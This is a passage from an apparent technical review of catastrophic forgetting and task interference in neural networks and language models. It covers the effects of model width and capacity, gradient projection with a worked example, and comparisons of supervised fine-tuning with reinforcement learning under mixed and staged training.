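Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, offer an explanation that fits most of these results. Width reduces forgetting only when it makes learning lazier, meaning that the hidden representations change less. Under the usual way of scaling a network, wider networks are lazier because each unit needs to change less to produce the same output. When Graldi and colleagues rescaled the outputs and step sizes so that representations changed as much in wide networks as in narrow ones, widening no longer reduced forgetting. Longer training also changes the representations more,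 which would explain the 2023 result. Learning can also be too lazy, as it was in the plant task. On a sequence of image tasks, Graldi and colleagues got the best final accuracy when the representations changed a little, and the best amount of change was the same at every width.

Larger networks can also forget less because they have spare capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6 million weights on a mix of English and Spanish text, then on Spanish alone. To protect the English, they penalised changes in the model's predictions on text it had generated itself. A model that had first seen 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, but one that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight got worse at English whenever its Spanish improved. Among models with the same loss before the new training, larger ones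 forgot less, but replay reduced forgetting much more than size did.

A larger model does not necessarily have more free capacity, because developers can also train it on more data. This may be one reason why comparisons of finished language models show little effect of size on forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on science questions. Under supervised fine-tuning, all three lost about the same amount of old ability for the same gain. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most of the abilities it tested, although smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources.

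Short tests can also make large models seem less prone to forgetting than they are. In experiments by Han and colleagues, models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights seemed to forget very little, with loss rising by about 0.1. But these models had seen few new tokens for their size, and forgetting appeared when the new training went on for longer, so the researchers conclude that it had only been delayed.

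Early training can also impair later learning. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained small feedforward networks first on images with random labels and then mostly on correctly labelled ones. Narrow networks ended up less accurate than equally wide networks that had started with correct labels, but in wide networks the difference almost disappeared. The narrow networks also reused more of the units that had been most active in the first phase.

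Harwani and Zheng found that language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights ended with a higher loss on English when the first half of their training was code, mathematics, German or Finnish instead of English. These models were also trained on only about half as much English, which probably accounts for part of the gap, though Harwani and Zheng say each half was mostly long enough for learning to level off. Replacing 30% of the updates with English batches throughout training lowered both the loss on English and the overall loss.

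### Tasks that pull in opposite directions

In Huang and colleagues' theory, no two tasks share a feature, so tasks compete only for capacity. The two-weight model had enough capacity for both tasks, and the damage came from overlap. Real tasks have both problems, but they can also help one another. If a rare task used the same feature as a common one, their utilities would add up, and the rare task would benefit from a feature the network would keep anyway. The theory also gives every task its own output weights, so two tasks can never require opposite answers from the same weights, which can happen in a language model.

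Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, say two tasks conflict when their loss gradients have a negative inner product, which is how Riemer and colleagues define interference. Conflict isn't necessarily harmful when tasks are trained together, because small steps down the summed gradient still lower the total loss. Yu and colleagues expected harm when conflict is combined with two other conditions, a large difference in gradient size, which lets one task dominate the sum, and a sharply curved loss, which makes a step help the dominant task less than its gradient suggests and hurt the other task more.

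Their remedy, projection, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. If g_A · g_B is negative, task A's gradient becomes

g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) × g_B

and task B's changes in the same way. Suppose g_A = (2, 0) and g_B = (−1, 1), so their inner product is −2. The projected gradients are (1, 1) and (0, 1).

| Gradient followed | Inner product with g_A | Inner product with g_B |
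|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Sum after projection, (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |

A small step against the plain sum of the gradients improves task A and leaves task B unchanged. After projection, the step improves both. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, projection reduces both to zero and learning stops.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms that learned sets of 10 and 50 tasks by reinforcement learning. A single network with projection solved all the tasks in the smaller set and about 70% in the larger one, while ordinary shared networks solved fewer than half in each. Separate networks for each task eventually did as well as projection, but needed 2 million more training samples for the smaller set and 15 million more for the larger one.

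*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) later compared projection and several related methods with simply adding up the losses, on both image and reinforcement learning tasks. Plain training was given the usual safeguards against overfitting and instability. None of the special methods was consistently better, and most took more time and memory. Kurin and colleagues suggest that these methods had helped partly by reducing overfitting. If so, better results after projection do not prove that conflicting gradients were the problem.

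### Mixed and staged training of language models

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, compared mixed and staged training under supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). They trained two language models, both already able to reason step by step, on mathematics, science, logic and programming, either together or one after another. The table gives the average change in percentage points on six tests when training could change every weight. The first row of each pair of methods gives the results for separate models, each trained and tested on only one subject.

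| Training | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, a model per subject | +5.5 | +3.8 |
| Supervised, mixed | +5.2 | +4.7 |
| Supervised, staged | −8.3 | −11.7 |
| Reinforcement, a model per subject | +9.3 | +6.5 |
| Reinforcement, mixed | +8.9 | +5.6 |
| Reinforcement, staged | +10.2 | +7.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning did serious damage only when the subjects were trained in stages. When they were mixed together, one model did about as well as four specialist models, so the conflict in the paper's title is mostly between stages. Reinforcement learning worked both ways and did slightly better in stages.

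In a separate test with the smaller model, supervised training on mathematics alone lowered accuracy on science from 34.9% to 28.0% and on logic from 31% to 15%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised accuracy on science to 42.5% and on logic to 33%. Supervised training on programming, however, raised accuracy on science by 3.5 points and left logic unchanged.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the weight changes, which were more than 200 times larger under supervised fine-tuning than under reinforcement learning. The changes for different subjects also overlapped considerably under supervised fine-tuning, while under reinforcement learning they were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.00001. Part of the explanation is that their method, like Lai and colleagues', scores each answer relative to the average for its question. The scores add up to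 zero, so any part of the gradient that all the answers share cancels out. The rest depends on how the answers differ, and answers from the same model to the same question tend to be similar.

They tested this by training a separate model on each subject and adding up the weight changes. The combined models kept about 95% of the specialists' accuracy under reinforcement learning and about 66% under supervised fine-tuning. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) also found that models trained by reinforcement learning combine with less conflict. But small changes are easier to add whatever their direction, so this success does not show that the right angles were essential. The right angles also cannot mean that the subjects were independent, since training on mathematics improved performance in science. That improvement depends on how the mathematics changes affect the answers to science questions,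 which the angle between two sets of weight changes does not measure.

The four subjects may be easy to combine because they all reward correct answers to well-defined problems. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on mathematics and open-ended chat, where a second model scored the answers, and found clear interference. Models trained on a mix of the two did worse at each than models trained on that task alone. Even when 90% of the examples were mathematics, the model was worse at mathematics than one trained only on mathematics. Training on one task and then the other also caused losses, especially in chat when mathematics came second.

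The gradients for mathematics and chat often conflicted during mixed training, so Cai and colleagues applied projection separately to each module of the transformer. The inner product of the gradients over the whole network can be positive even when they conflict in one module. If it is 3 in one module and −2 in another, the total is positive and ordinary projection does nothing, while modular projection corrects the second module. Across mathematics, chat and following instructions, modular projection beat plain mixing by 4.3 points on a Llama model and 4.5 on a Qwen model, and it also did better than projection over the whole network. Changing the proportions of mathematics and chat did not close the gap, but better-tuned plain mixing might, so Kurin and colleagues' objection may still apply.

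Some tasks can also dominate a mix without appearing more often. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) reports that certain tasks produced much larger gradients than others during mixed reinforcement learning. The shared weights therefore moved mainly to suit those tasks, yet the models sometimes improved on them far less than on tasks with small gradients. In Huang and colleagues' linear networks, features with a large pull on the weights also lower the loss a lot, so they are worth keeping. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that in reinforcement learning, a task can drive much of the change in the shared weights without a matching gain in performance.
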